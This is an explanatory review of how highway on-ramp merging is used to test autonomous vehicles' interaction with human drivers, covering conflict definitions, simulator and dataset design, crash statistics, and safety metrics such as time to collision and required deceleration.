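# Highway merging as a test of how autonomous vehicles interact with human drivers

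## What a merging conflict is and why it tests an autonomous vehicle

In highway merging, a vehicle moves from an on-ramp into the traffic already on a highway. The ramp lane ends, so the driver has to find a gap in the neighbouring lane. Sometimes another vehicle is about to fill that gap, and one of the two has to go first. Researchers use this conflict to test whether the software of an autonomous vehicle (AV), meaning a vehicle whose software does the driving in the situation under test, can safely and predictably settle the order with a human driver.

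Consider an ordinary merge, with invented but realistic numbers. A car on the ramp, the merging vehicle, is travelling at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h) and is 110 metres from the merge point, where the two paths meet. A car already in the lane, the highway vehicle, is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and is 150 metres from the same point. At these speeds, both would reach it in five seconds. For the first second, neither driver changes speed. Then the driver on the ramp accelerates, gaining 1.5 m/s every second. At two seconds, the highway driver sees this and brakes gently, losing 2 m/s every second. At four seconds, the cars are moving at almost the same speed, with the merging vehicle about 19 metres ahead, measured front to front. It passes the merge point first, roughly half a second later.

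If the driver on the ramp had instead braked gently after the first second while the highway driver held speed, the highway vehicle would have gone first. The merging vehicle would have been 16 metres behind it, slowed to 14 m/s, with its driver looking for another gap. If both drivers had accelerated by 1.5 m/s every second, they would have arrived within a quarter of a second of each other, with the faster car behind.

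*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) shows a real merge of this kind from highD, a dataset of recorded highway traffic. The merging vehicle was ahead of the highway vehicle but much slower. Its driver accelerated, the highway driver slowed down, and the merging vehicle went in front. The merging driver then kept accelerating, which helped keep the gap open, and the highway driver stopped braking.

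### Conflict and interaction

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) define terms for such scenes in *Defining interactions*. They reviewed work on road users from safety engineering, game theory, sociology and linguistics, and found that researchers used the same words for different things. In their view, the scenes all involved a contest over the order in which road users get access to some piece of road. They call this a *space-sharing conflict*, which they define as an observable situation from which one can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future.

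Safety engineers already had a narrower term, *traffic conflict*, which a 1977 workshop defined as a situation in which road users are so close in space and time that they will shortly collide unless somebody changes course or speed. If the highway vehicle in the example were 30 metres nearer to the merge point, there would be no collision course, because it would arrive a full second before the merging vehicle and, being faster, pull away. But if the driver on the ramp looked ready to race for the spot, an onlooker could still reasonably suppose that both drivers wanted it, and a collision course might yet develop. Markkula and colleagues treat such cases as central, but the older term excludes them. It also includes some situations that an observer would not see as space-sharing conflicts, such as two cars on a collision course at a crossroads when one faces a red light and the observer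 expects its driver to stop.

Because the definition uses the word "infer", whether a conflict exists depends on the observer. The driver on the ramp may have seen the highway vehicle in the mirror and regard the conflict as obvious, while the highway driver has noticed nothing. A researcher with a recording knows both trajectories but neither driver's intentions, and may only be able to call the conflict a potential one. Markkula and colleagues defend this dependence on the observer on the ground that drivers themselves have no better information, and a driver who suspects a conflict has to respond whether or not the other driver suspects it too. A conflict can also end for one observer without anyone moving differently, because that observer has learned more. Like a human driver, an AV has to infer what the other driver means to do.

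People who test driving software in simulation often want a definition of conflict that a computer can check. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a conflict whenever two vehicles reach the same location within a short, fixed time of each other. This is easy to compute from the simulator's position logs and works well for finding dangerous scenarios. But the definition ignores what drivers intend, so it would count two cars that pass through the same spot a moment apart even if an onlooker could see that one driver had decided to wait long before.

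Markkula and colleagues define an *interaction* as a situation in which a space-sharing conflict influences the behaviour of at least two road users, meaning that each would have behaved differently without it. In their example, a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a car goes by at constant speed, its driver paying no visible attention. This is not an interaction, because only the pedestrian adapted. The same is true on a ramp when a driver lifts off the accelerator and merges behind a highway vehicle whose driver never noticed. The merge goes well, but a researcher can learn very little from it about how two drivers resolve a conflict together.

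Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are ambiguous. A driver might see the pedestrian and then deliberately look away and hold speed to show that the car will not yield. That would count as an interaction, but from the outside it could look just like inattention. Speed traces alone may therefore not be enough to tell whether a highway driver who did nothing was ignoring the merging vehicle or refusing to let it in.

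Two-way influence matters for AVs because much of their planning software does not fully account for it. An interaction-aware controller is planning software that predicts how nearby drivers will respond to the AV's manoeuvres and plans accordingly. Siebinga and colleagues point out that such controllers treat the human as someone who responds to the AV, whereas in a real merge each driver also tries to influence the other.

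Most of that influence comes from how the vehicles move. Markkula and colleagues define *implicit communication* as behaviour that affects a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal or a request. In the example, the ramp driver's acceleration both sped up the car and gave the highway driver information. Explicit communication, such as a headlight flash or a hand wave, signals without changing how the sender moves or what the sender sees. Human drivers can also communicate implicitly by visibly turning to look, but an AV's sensors do not usually point at what they are detecting, so it can communicate implicitly only through its movement. Other drivers can read a signal into a movement even when none was intended. For example, if an AV on a ramp slows a little for its passengers' comfort, a highway driver may well take that as an offer to yield.

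### What the on-ramp tests, and what it leaves out

Siebinga and colleagues call highway merging "especially intricate" because speeds are high and the drivers have several ways to resolve the conflict. Either driver can speed up or slow down, and the highway driver can also move over if the next lane is free. Because no single solution is correct in advance, an AV has to work out which one the other driver is choosing and adapt to it, or make its own choice clear early enough for the other driver to adapt.

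A merging AV has to act quickly, because at 30 m/s a second's hesitation uses up 30 metres. A driver who wants to overtake can usually try again later, but *Collision risk analysis in the merging area of interchanges*, a 2025 simulation study, describes a merge as a mandatory lane change within a limited length. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) lists merging segments, intersections and roundabouts among the bottlenecks where tight limits on space and time make the interaction between AVs and human drivers especially pronounced. Gestures and eye contact are of little use between two cars at highway speed. A turn signal shows that a driver wants to merge, but not whether they plan to go in front of or behind the other car. So merging mostly tests how well the AV interprets other cars' movements and how easily human drivers can interpret its own.

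The on-ramp is also convenient for experiments. The simplest version needs two vehicles and one merge point, and a few starting speeds and distances determine how hard the conflict is. A researcher can run the same conflict many times and change one of these values at a time.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reviews how developers evaluate interaction-aware controllers. It finds that they mostly report measures such as speed profiles, computing time and safety margins, usually from simulations with no human driver. Researchers who study people's reactions to AVs have mostly used "dummy" vehicles that follow a program and cannot react. Scarì and colleagues chose a highway merge in a driving simulator to bring interaction-aware controllers and human drivers together.

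Markkula and colleagues sort space-sharing conflicts into five prototypes, and a merging test covers only one. The others are crossing paths, an obstructed path, and two kinds of head-on approach, one on open ground and one where the road is too narrow to pass. A basic on-ramp test has no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic, so it does not test how a vehicle responds to the glances and small body movements, such as leaning forward at the kerb, that show what a pedestrian is about to do.

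Driving software fails in various ways. Chen and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo, an industrial driving system, on straight roads in simulation. Their method found as many as 12 distinct types of collision in one run, while two earlier search methods found 6 and 10. Software that reliably avoids one type could still be poor at avoiding the others.

An autonomous vehicle could pass every merging test and still fail in a freeway construction zone. In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The problem was construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes robotaxis driving through them, which led the state's motor vehicle department to bar the company from its freeways.

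### Crashes at ramps

The best official count for the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, published in August 2025. About 10.9 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes in 2023, and 321,184 of them, just under 3%, were on entrance or exit ramps. Of the vehicles on ramps, 913 were in fatal crashes and 64,475 were in crashes with injuries. Among vehicles in crashes involving one or two vehicles, 556,309, or 5.7%, were merging or changing lanes. About 85% of these were in crashes that damaged only property, and 838 were in fatal crashes.

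Neither figure isolates merging conflicts. The ramp count combines exits with entrances and classifies each vehicle by the road it was on, so it would exclude a highway vehicle struck in its own lane just past the ramp. The manoeuvre count includes every ordinary lane change. The published tables are not detailed enough to show how many of the crashes in these totals followed from two drivers contesting a merge.

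Crash totals also understate the risk of merging because ramps are short. *Collision risk analysis in the merging area of interchanges* cites an earlier finding that merging areas on expressways have four to six times the accident rate of basic road sections. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) describes an extreme case on the US-101 freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an on-ramp from another freeway is followed by an off-ramp only 100 metres later. The site has had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and drivers brake hard there at over 70 times the average rate for California freeways. It is what engineers call a weaving section, which is harder than a plain on-ramp because vehicles leaving the freeway cut across those entering.

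*Crash Risk Prediction Modeling Based on the Traffic Conflict Technique* (2016) lists side and rear-end collisions as the most frequent crashes at merging areas. *Crash analysis of mountainous freeways with high bridge and tunnel ratios* (2020) reports 32.1% sideswipes, 29.0% rear-end collisions and 28.5% collisions with fixtures, but these figures combine interchanges with service areas and come from unusual roads. On the bridges and in the tunnels of the same roads, sideswipes made up only about 13% of crashes. The frequency of sideswipes and rear-end collisions near merges is roughly what one would expect from the conflict itself. If neither driver gives way, the cars collide side by side. If one brakes late and hard to give way, a car behind may run into the back.

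The danger may also continue past the merge point. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which 63 people drove near motorway ramps among varying shares of automated trucks. Excluding the 300 metres before each merge, it counts 113 close rear-end conflicts, 100 of them in weaving sections, at a median of 218 metres past the merge. Time to collision is the time left before contact if both vehicles keep their speeds and paths. The shortest time to collision in each conflict had a median of 0.61 seconds, and 44% of the conflicts coincided with a logged contact. The share of automated trucks made no detectable difference to how often these conflicts happened. Because the analysis left out the approach, it cannot show whether the stretch after a merge is more dangerous than the one before, but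 it suggests that an experiment that stops recording at the merge point could miss many close conflicts.

### Surprise and excessive caution

Markkula and colleagues describe two broad ways an AV can fail at interacting with people. It may behave in ways that human road users do not expect, which can lead to crashes, or it may be so cautious that it causes congestion and frustration.

An AV on the ramp can surprise a highway driver by changing its plan partway through the merge. Suppose it accelerates after the first second, as the human driver did in the opening example, but then brakes at three seconds, with 41 metres left to the merge point. The highway driver has already slowed to let it in, so both vehicles are now slowing for each other while traffic comes up behind. Either action might have been safe if the AV had taken it alone and early, but the combination misled the highway driver.

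A vehicle that cautiously slows or stops before merging needs a larger gap behind it. If it enters the lane below traffic speed and accelerates steadily to match it, the vehicle behind gains on it by the square of the speed difference divided by twice the acceleration. With traffic at 30 m/s and the merging vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s², that distance is 16 metres if it enters at 22 m/s, and 225 metres if it has stopped at the end of the ramp to wait for a safer moment. The highway driver behind must brake unless they are at least that far back, plus a car length and some margin.

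In busy traffic, a gap of that size may not come for a long time. An AV that stops on the ramp to wait for one would pass a test that counted only collisions, but the drivers queuing behind it would also have to join the highway from a standstill.

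## Choosing the road layout, priority rule and starting conditions

In a test with only one highway vehicle, an AV can stop at the end of the ramp, let that vehicle pass and then merge onto an empty road without holding anyone up. The faults a test can reveal therefore depend on the layout, rules and starting positions that researchers choose. Most of these choices trade realism against control over how the conflict begins.

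### From two converging lanes to a real ramp

In the simplest layout, two lanes become one at a fixed merge point, so researchers can place the vehicles at exact distances from the conflict. On most real ramps, the driver enters an acceleration lane beside the highway and can move over anywhere along it. *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024) describes three habits among drivers in exiD, a set of drone recordings from German highway entries and exits: merging near the start of the lane, merging around the middle, and waiting until the end. With this layout, researchers can test whether an AV picks a sensible place to merge, but they cannot set the vehicles' distances to the merge point in advance because its location depends on what the drivers do during the conflict.

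The length of the merging lane limits how long drivers have to merge. *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports lanes about 160 to 220 metres long at four exiD sites, measured from where drivers may first cross the line to the end of the taper. A vehicle at 30 m/s covers that distance in five to seven seconds. A short lane forces drivers to settle who goes first quickly, so the trials resemble one another. A long lane gives them room to drop back or delay the decision, so more trials will probably involve no real contest over who goes first. Drivers do not always keep to the layout. At two of the sites, about 5% and 7% of merging vehicles crossed the solid line before the permitted stretch began.

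In most countries a merging driver has to give way to traffic already on the highway. Including this rule makes a test more realistic but its results harder to interpret. If the highway vehicle goes first, that may be because of the rule or because it was ahead anyway. Local customs can also affect who goes first. Scarì and colleagues note that German drivers customarily let vehicles merge, while drivers elsewhere may be less inclined to. Without a priority rule, the order depends only on the vehicles' movements and the drivers' inclinations.

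Researchers can also vary the priority rule. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) reports a simulator experiment at a four-way intersection. The researchers swapped the vehicles' starting positions to give the human right of way in some trials and the AV in others, and one further scenario left it ambiguous. The AV matched its speed to the participant's so that both arrived at about the same time. Matching speeds this way should also work on a ramp, where it would produce a conflict whatever speed the participant preferred. But the AV's approach then differs from trial to trial, and if a participant slows early to let the AV through, the AV may slow too.

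If drivers have only pedals, each vehicle's state is just its position along its track and its speed. Steering adds much of what makes real merging difficult, because the merging driver can drift towards the line to show intent and the highway driver can move over. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, give each simulated vehicle five actions: hold speed, accelerate, decelerate, steer left and steer right. If the highway driver can change lanes, researchers also have to decide what traffic, if any, to put in the next lane. They may need many trials to observe a lane change, since only 3.3% of the highway drivers analysed by Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, responded by changing lanes.

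In surrounding traffic, a merging vehicle has to choose among gaps, so the interaction is no longer only about which of two vehicles goes first. *TGLD* (2025) describes a merging experiment with 36 drivers in a surround-screen simulator at Tsinghua University. The merging vehicle had to account for vehicles in its own lane and in the target lane. All vehicles except the human-driven one started at 15 m/s, with 50 metres between two of the automated ones. A set-up like this can show whether an AV waits too long or picks a poor gap. But trials that start the same way soon diverge as each vehicle responds to the others. A highway driver who brakes may also be reacting to the car in front instead of the merging vehicle.

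*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) reuses a very simple merging scenario and defends the simplification by comparing it to car-following experiments, in which researchers strip down the environment to isolate what drivers respond to before moving on to realistic traffic. That is a good reason to start with a simple test, but it does not show that the results will carry over to a real ramp.

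### The Delft scenario

This study reuses a scenario that Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) of Delft University of Technology described in *Interactive Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*. They took the simplest option for almost every choice above. In a coupled driving simulator, two people drive separate vehicles in the same virtual scene. Both participants see the vehicles from above on a screen and control only their own acceleration. Two tracks meet at a fixed merge point, there is no other traffic, and neither driver has right of way.

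Each track has three 50-metre sections. The first is a tunnel, where participants watch both vehicles move at constant speed but cannot control them. They gain control once both vehicles have left the tunnel, so the interaction has an exact starting time and each driver has already seen how fast the other is going. In the second section, the approach, they have to settle who goes first. In the third, one vehicle follows the other in a single lane. The starting speeds average 10 m/s (36 km/h), so the approach lasts about five seconds. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s would have a similar amount of time on the shortest of the four exiD lanes.

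In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) gave both drivers similar motives. They told participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and that this was neither a game nor a race. The steering wheel did not steer the vehicle, but it vibrated more strongly the further the driver strayed from the initial speed. After a collision, participants had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than a whole trial. A screen separated the participants, and they wore headphones playing music, so they could communicate only through their vehicles' movements.

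The researchers set the starting positions using the *projected headway*, which is the distance between the two front bumpers when the first vehicle reaches the merge point if both keep their initial speeds. They chose it because it does not depend on the track's dimensions or on when the vehicles' positions are measured. They also varied the difference in initial speed. Each condition's name gives the projected headway in metres and then the speed difference in tenths of a metre per second. A positive headway means the left vehicle is ahead, and a positive speed difference means it is faster.

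In condition -2_8, the right vehicle would reach the merge point 2 metres ahead, but the left vehicle is 0.8 m/s faster. Their speeds average 10 m/s, so the right vehicle travels at 9.6 m/s and the left at 10.4 m/s. The right vehicle leaves the tunnel first and is about 5.7 metres ahead when the drivers gain control. If neither driver did anything, the left vehicle would gain 0.8 metres every second, and after 4.6 seconds the lead would be down to 2 metres, just as the right vehicle reached the merge point.

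The vehicles are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. With the front bumpers 2 metres apart, the last 2.5 metres of the right vehicle would overlap the front of the left one, so at least one driver has to change speed. The same applies to any projected headway shorter than 4.5 metres. The vehicles would first touch slightly before the merge point, because they have width and their tracks converge. A longer headway prevents a collision at the merge point but not necessarily a later one. A follower travelling 0.8 m/s faster than the leader and half a metre behind its rear bumper would catch up in less than a second.

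The experiment used 11 conditions:

| | Right 4 m ahead | Right 2 m ahead | Level | Left 2 m ahead | Left 4 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 0.8 m/s faster | -4_8 | -2_8 | 0_8 | | 4_8 |
| Equal speeds | -4_0 | | 0_0 | | 4_0 |
| Right 0.8 m/s faster | -4_-8 | | 0_-8 | 2_-8 | 4_-8 |

Every condition except 0_0 has a mirror image (2_-8, for example, is -2_8 with the sides swapped). Because neither side has priority, the 11 conditions amount to six different conflicts. With a right-of-way rule, the researchers would have to treat each mirror image as a separate problem. They used a pilot experiment to estimate where the advantage passes from one driver to the other, and avoided that region except in the neutral condition 0_0. The design therefore covers fairly clear-cut conflicts better than evenly balanced ones.

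Nine pairs of drivers went through each condition ten times in random order. This repetition makes it possible to separate the effect of the starting conditions from differences between pairs. But each driver also merged 110 times against the same opponent, and Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned each other's habits. They add that speeds are easier to judge from above than from a driver's seat.

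### Why arrival times are not enough

Headway and relative speed describe the starting state more fully than the difference in arrival times does. That difference is zero in both 0_0 and 0_8, but the drivers see different scenes. In 0_0 the vehicles are side by side all the way, while in 0_8 the right vehicle is 3.8 metres ahead when the drivers gain control and the left one is catching up. The Delft results show that headway and relative speed each affect who goes first.

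A difference in arrival times cannot show whether two vehicles would collide, because the distance between them also depends on their speed. At 10 m/s, vehicles arriving 0.2 seconds apart are 2 metres apart front to front, so 4.5-metre cars would collide. At 30 m/s they are 6 metres apart and would not. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses arrival times to search its recordings for interactions, counting any pair of vehicles whose times to the shared point are within three seconds of each other. This is reasonable as a first filter, but at 30 m/s it includes vehicles up to 90 metres apart.

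### Taking layouts and conditions from recorded traffic

A researcher who wants a realistic ramp has to decide which ramp to copy. Before recording merges for their HOMER dataset, Holley and colleagues surveyed more than 50,000 on-ramps in the United States to learn how they varied in five respects: the speed category of the ramp, the speed category of the highway, the number of highway lanes, the length of the acceleration lane and the slope of the ramp. They then picked sites iteratively to cover as much of this variation as they could. The eight chosen sites, five in Virginia, two in Michigan and one in Ohio, span 80–90% of the range of each factor. At each site, two roadside lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, tracked the traffic for several hours.

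Choosing sites this way is much better than picking a convenient ramp near the laboratory, but the 80–90% coverage applies to each factor separately. A ramp that combines a short lane, a steep slope and a fast highway could be harder than all eight sites, even if each of those features appears in at least one of them. The sites presumably miss the extremes of the range, which may include the shortest lanes, where an AV has the least time to merge.

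Most researchers work from public recordings instead. Four datasets are in common use:

| Dataset | Where and how | Amount | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Two California freeways, from tall buildings, 2005–06 | 1.5 hours, 9,206 vehicles | Ramp merges in dense traffic |
| highD | Six sites near Cologne, by drone, 2017–18 | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles | Ramps in 3 of 60 recordings |
| exiD | Seven German entries and exits, by drone, 2021 | Over 16 hours, 69,172 vehicles | The main subject |
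| INTERACTION (merging sites only) | One in Germany, one in China, by drone | 2.2 hours, 10,933 vehicles | An urban zipper merge and a highway entrance |

All four datasets give each vehicle's position and speed over time, but the largest isn't necessarily the best for a merging test. highD is the largest, yet nearly all of it shows highway without ramps, as Li and colleagues point out in their forced-merging paper. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, flew their drone only in daytime and in sunny, windless weather. The drone filmed about 420 metres of road, and half the vehicles were in view for less than 13.6 seconds, so the start of a merge may be missing. They also report that tracking errors in NGSIM produce collisions that never happened, and that no NGSIM vehicle averaged more than 75 km/h despite a 105 km/h limit. A test based on NGSIM would therefore cover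 merging in congestion.

INTERACTION contains many contested merges because Zhan and colleagues chose busy places and rush hours, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such merges are. Almost 95% of the vehicles at its two merging sites were recorded at the Chinese one. exiD is the closest match to an ordinary highway ramp and comes with detailed maps, but Li and colleagues could use only four of its seven sites to study single merges. Of the other three, one has two merges in a row, one is a weaving area, and one was recorded without the end of the acceleration lane. Li and colleagues consider it unreliable to analyse the four usable sites together because drivers behaved so differently at each.

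Researchers using recorded traffic cannot choose the starting conditions or put the same two drivers through a conflict twice. Recordings also don't show what the drivers did with their pedals, since speeds and accelerations have to be reconstructed from positions. Siebinga and colleagues give an example of how uncontrolled starting conditions can mislead. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) uses the INTERACTION dataset to study drivers' social preferences, labelling highway drivers "rude" if they passed the merging car and "courteous" if they slowed for it. But a driver who was already well ahead would pass in any case, so the label may describe the starting positions more than the driver's preferences.

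Recordings are more useful for finding which starting conditions occur. A researcher can measure both vehicles' positions and speeds at a chosen moment in each merge and use the resulting distributions to set up a simulator. The distributions depend on the moment chosen, and Li and colleagues count at least 12 combinations of start and end points that researchers have used for a merge. On a parallel lane, calculating a projected headway also requires choosing a merge point. Zhan and colleagues use the place where the vehicle crossed over, but the driver may have chosen that place in response to the other vehicle. A starting condition calculated this way already contains part of the outcome. A fixed reference, such as the end of the solid line, avoids this problem but does not mark where the conflict took place.

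Using each starting condition as often as it occurs in traffic would also waste most of the trials. A vehicle that began behind the merging one drew alongside and ended up in front of it in fewer than 6% of the exiD merges that Li and colleagues studied. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) likewise describes forced merges at congested ramps as rare in recorded traffic. Researchers who want to see contested merges have to include a much higher share of them than drivers meet on the road. To estimate how often an AV would fail in traffic, they then have to weight the results for each condition by how common it is.

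## Measuring who went first, how close it came and what it cost the human driver

Two AVs could each make the same merge from the same starting positions and enter ahead of the highway vehicle without hitting it. One might only make the highway driver ease off the accelerator, while the other might force the driver to brake as hard as the car allows. A researcher who recorded only crashes and merging order would score the two AVs equally.

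An invented merge can show how the measures work. A merging car is 80 metres from the merge point at 20 m/s, and a highway car is 130 metres away at 30 m/s. Both are 4.5 metres long. If neither driver changes speed, the merging car reaches the merge point first, after four seconds. The highway car just misses it there, but it is 10 m/s faster and hits the merging car from behind about half a second after the merging car got there.

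### Order, gap and collisions

*Merging order* is which vehicle reaches the merge point first. Researchers report the percentage of trials in which the merging vehicle went first, usually leaving out trials that ended in a collision. The measure does not show how narrowly the first vehicle got through, and it depends heavily on the starting conditions. In the Delft simulator experiment, Siebinga and colleagues found that the same side went first in every collision-free trial in five of the 11 conditions. An AV tested only in those five could match the human merging order even if it interacted poorly with human drivers.

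The *gap at the merge* is the distance between the two front bumpers when the first vehicle reaches the merge point, minus that vehicle's length. In the example it is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 metres. This would be acceptable in a slow queue where both cars were moving at the same speed, but it is nearly a crash when one car is closing at 10 m/s. Dividing the front-to-front distance by the follower's speed gives the *time headway*, here 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33 seconds, which also ignores the difference in speed. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) notes that regulators in several countries use time headway in their recommendations and as a threshold for fines.

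*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one vehicle leaving a piece of road and the other entering it. In the example, the rear of the merging car clears the merge point 0.11 seconds before the highway car arrives. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, point out that nobody can know this value until the event is over, so it cannot serve as a warning. At a merge, a positive value also doesn't rule out a crash, because the vehicles go on to share a lane. The cars in the example crash about 0.2 seconds later.

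The *collision rate* is the number of collisions divided by the number of trials. It is easy to interpret, but it gives no information about the trials without a collision, which are usually the great majority. An AV can also have a low collision rate because of the human driver's skill. If the merging car in the example is an AV that holds its speed whatever happens, only the highway driver can prevent the crash.

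### Time to collision and required deceleration

*Time to collision* is the gap divided by the speed difference:

time to collision = gap ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

When the merging car reaches the merge point, the time to collision is 5.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55 seconds. The formula works only while the follower is faster, so a car following half a metre behind another at exactly the same speed has no time to collision, although even slight braking by the leader could cause a crash. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of freeway conflicts, also leaves out pairs of vehicles closing at less than half a foot per second.

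Before the merge point, the vehicles are in different lanes, and the usual time-to-collision calculation often fails. Westhofen and colleagues explain that it suits car-following but gives an infinite value in many other scenes, because a simple forecast rarely puts two vehicles in the same place at the same moment. One solution is to measure each car's distance to the merge point and treat the cars as if they were already in one lane. In the example, this gives a starting gap of 130 − 80 − 4.5 = 45.5 metres and a time to collision of 4.55 seconds. A more exact method predicts the outlines of both vehicles and finds the first moment they overlap. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that the one-lane simplification can be off by roughly 20%, even when the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds.

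*Required deceleration* is the constant braking with which the follower would just avoid hitting the vehicle ahead:

required deceleration = (speed difference)² ÷ (2 × gap)

At the merge point, the required deceleration is 10² ÷ (2 × 5.5), or about 9.1 m/s². This measure distinguishes between cases that have the same time to collision. A car closing at 1 m/s on another 0.55 metres ahead also has 0.55 seconds left, but it can avoid contact by braking at 0.9 m/s². Combining the two formulas explains the difference, because required deceleration equals the speed difference divided by twice the time to collision.

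The formula assumes that the follower brakes immediately and that the leader holds its speed. Westhofen and colleagues also give a version that includes the leader's acceleration. If the merging car accelerates at 1 m/s², the highway car needs 1 m/s² less braking, so the two drivers can share the required change in speed.

### What it costs to settle the order late

The table shows the example second by second. The merging car holds its speed, and only the highway car brakes. The last column uses an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds for the highway driver.

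| Highway driver responds at | Gap | Time to collision | Braking needed if immediate | Braking needed after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45.5 m | 4.55 s | 1.1 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| 1 s | 35.5 m | 3.55 s | 1.4 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| 2 s | 25.5 m | 2.55 s | 2.0 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 3 s | 15.5 m | 1.55 s | 3.2 m/s² | Too late to avoid contact |
| 4 s | 5.5 m | 0.55 s | 9.1 m/s² | Too late to avoid contact |

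The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, but the required braking rises faster the longer the driver waits. Waiting two seconds adds 0.9 m/s², and waiting two more adds another 7.1 m/s². Braking at 9.1 m/s² is close to the limit of what a car can do on a dry road, and a driver who needed to brake that hard on a wet one would probably crash. In a test on a dry virtual road, though, the merging car would go first and nobody would crash, just as if the driver had braked gently at the start.

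Late braking also endangers the traffic behind. Suppose a third car follows the highway car at 30 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. The third car can avoid a collision by braking at 1.1 m/s² if the highway car brakes at that rate from the start, but it needs 9.1 m/s² if the highway car waits four seconds and then brakes at 9.1 m/s². This second near-crash would not appear in a test with only two vehicles.

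None of these values shows which driver caused the problem. In the Waymo paper *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues distinguish an initiator, who first does something surprising, from a responder, who has to act on it. They judge surprise by what an outside observer would expect in that traffic, and they keep it separate from legal fault. This distinction is a reason for merging tests to report each vehicle's braking separately. If the AV repeatedly enters at 20 m/s in front of faster traffic and the human driver does all the braking, the average over both vehicles would be only half of the human driver's braking.

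### Conflict resolution time

Siebinga and colleagues measure how long two drivers take to settle a merge with a single number, the *conflict resolution time*. It runs from the start of the interaction until the first moment when the vehicles would no longer collide if both kept their current speeds. To find that moment, the researchers project both vehicles forward at their current speeds from each time step of the recording and check for a collision at three places: the first point where the sides could touch, the merge point and the end of the track.

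They treat this time as a measure of difficulty, and their data mostly support that. The median time was highest when the drivers started level and at equal speeds, and lowest when one driver had a lead and the speeds were equal. With equal starting speeds, each additional metre of projected headway for the driver who went first shortened the time by about a quarter of a second.

The result depends on how far ahead the calculation extends. Suppose the highway driver in the worked example brakes at 2 m/s² from the start. On an endless road, the cars stay on a collision course until their speeds match, after five seconds. If the calculation stops 50 metres past the merge point, where the Delft track ends, the conflict is over after about 1.7 seconds. The starting moment matters just as much, and researchers have to choose one on a real ramp, where no tunnel exit marks it. They can compare conflict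 resolution times only if they set both the starting moment and the distance ahead in the same way.

The measure also records only the first time the conflict is resolved. In one trial that Siebinga and colleagues describe, the right vehicle went first with about 4 metres to spare, but the two vehicles then returned to a collision course while one was following the other. To track such changes, the researchers calculate a *level of conflict* for each possible order throughout the trial. They plot the headway between the vehicles against the average distance the two have travelled, so the slope of the line depends on their relative speed. They then calculate how far the line would have to turn to clear the region where the vehicles overlap, and divide that angle by the largest possible angle. The level runs from −1 to 1. It is positive while the vehicles are on a collision course, and when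 it reaches 1 for one order, that order is no longer achievable.

A short conflict resolution time is not always good. An AV that brakes hard whenever it sees another vehicle near the merge point would resolve every conflict quickly but show the excessive caution described earlier. The measure also does not show how hard anyone braked, so researchers need to read it alongside required deceleration.

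### Choosing a threshold

Researchers need a threshold to count near-crashes, and Salah and colleagues give a time to collision of 1.5 seconds as a common one. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, a vehicle at this threshold must brake at 3.3 m/s² to avoid a collision. At a difference of 2 m/s, it must brake at only 0.7 m/s², which most drivers would hardly notice. At 20 m/s, the threshold excludes a vehicle with two seconds left, even though it must brake at 5 m/s². In the worked example, the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds just after the three-second mark. By then, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can no longer avoid the crash by braking.

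It is better to start from what the responding driver can reasonably do. If that driver needs a certain reaction time and should not have to brake harder than a certain limit, then:

minimum time to collision = reaction time + speed difference ÷ (2 × braking limit)

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, give values for a related case, in which an AV turns into a road and merges with traffic that has priority. That traffic should not have to slow down. If it does, the rules allow for a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of at most 3 m/s². In the worked example, these values set a minimum of about 3.2 seconds, and the merging car falls below it after 1.4 seconds. For motorway entries, the rules refer to the lane-change parameters in a separate United Nations regulation.

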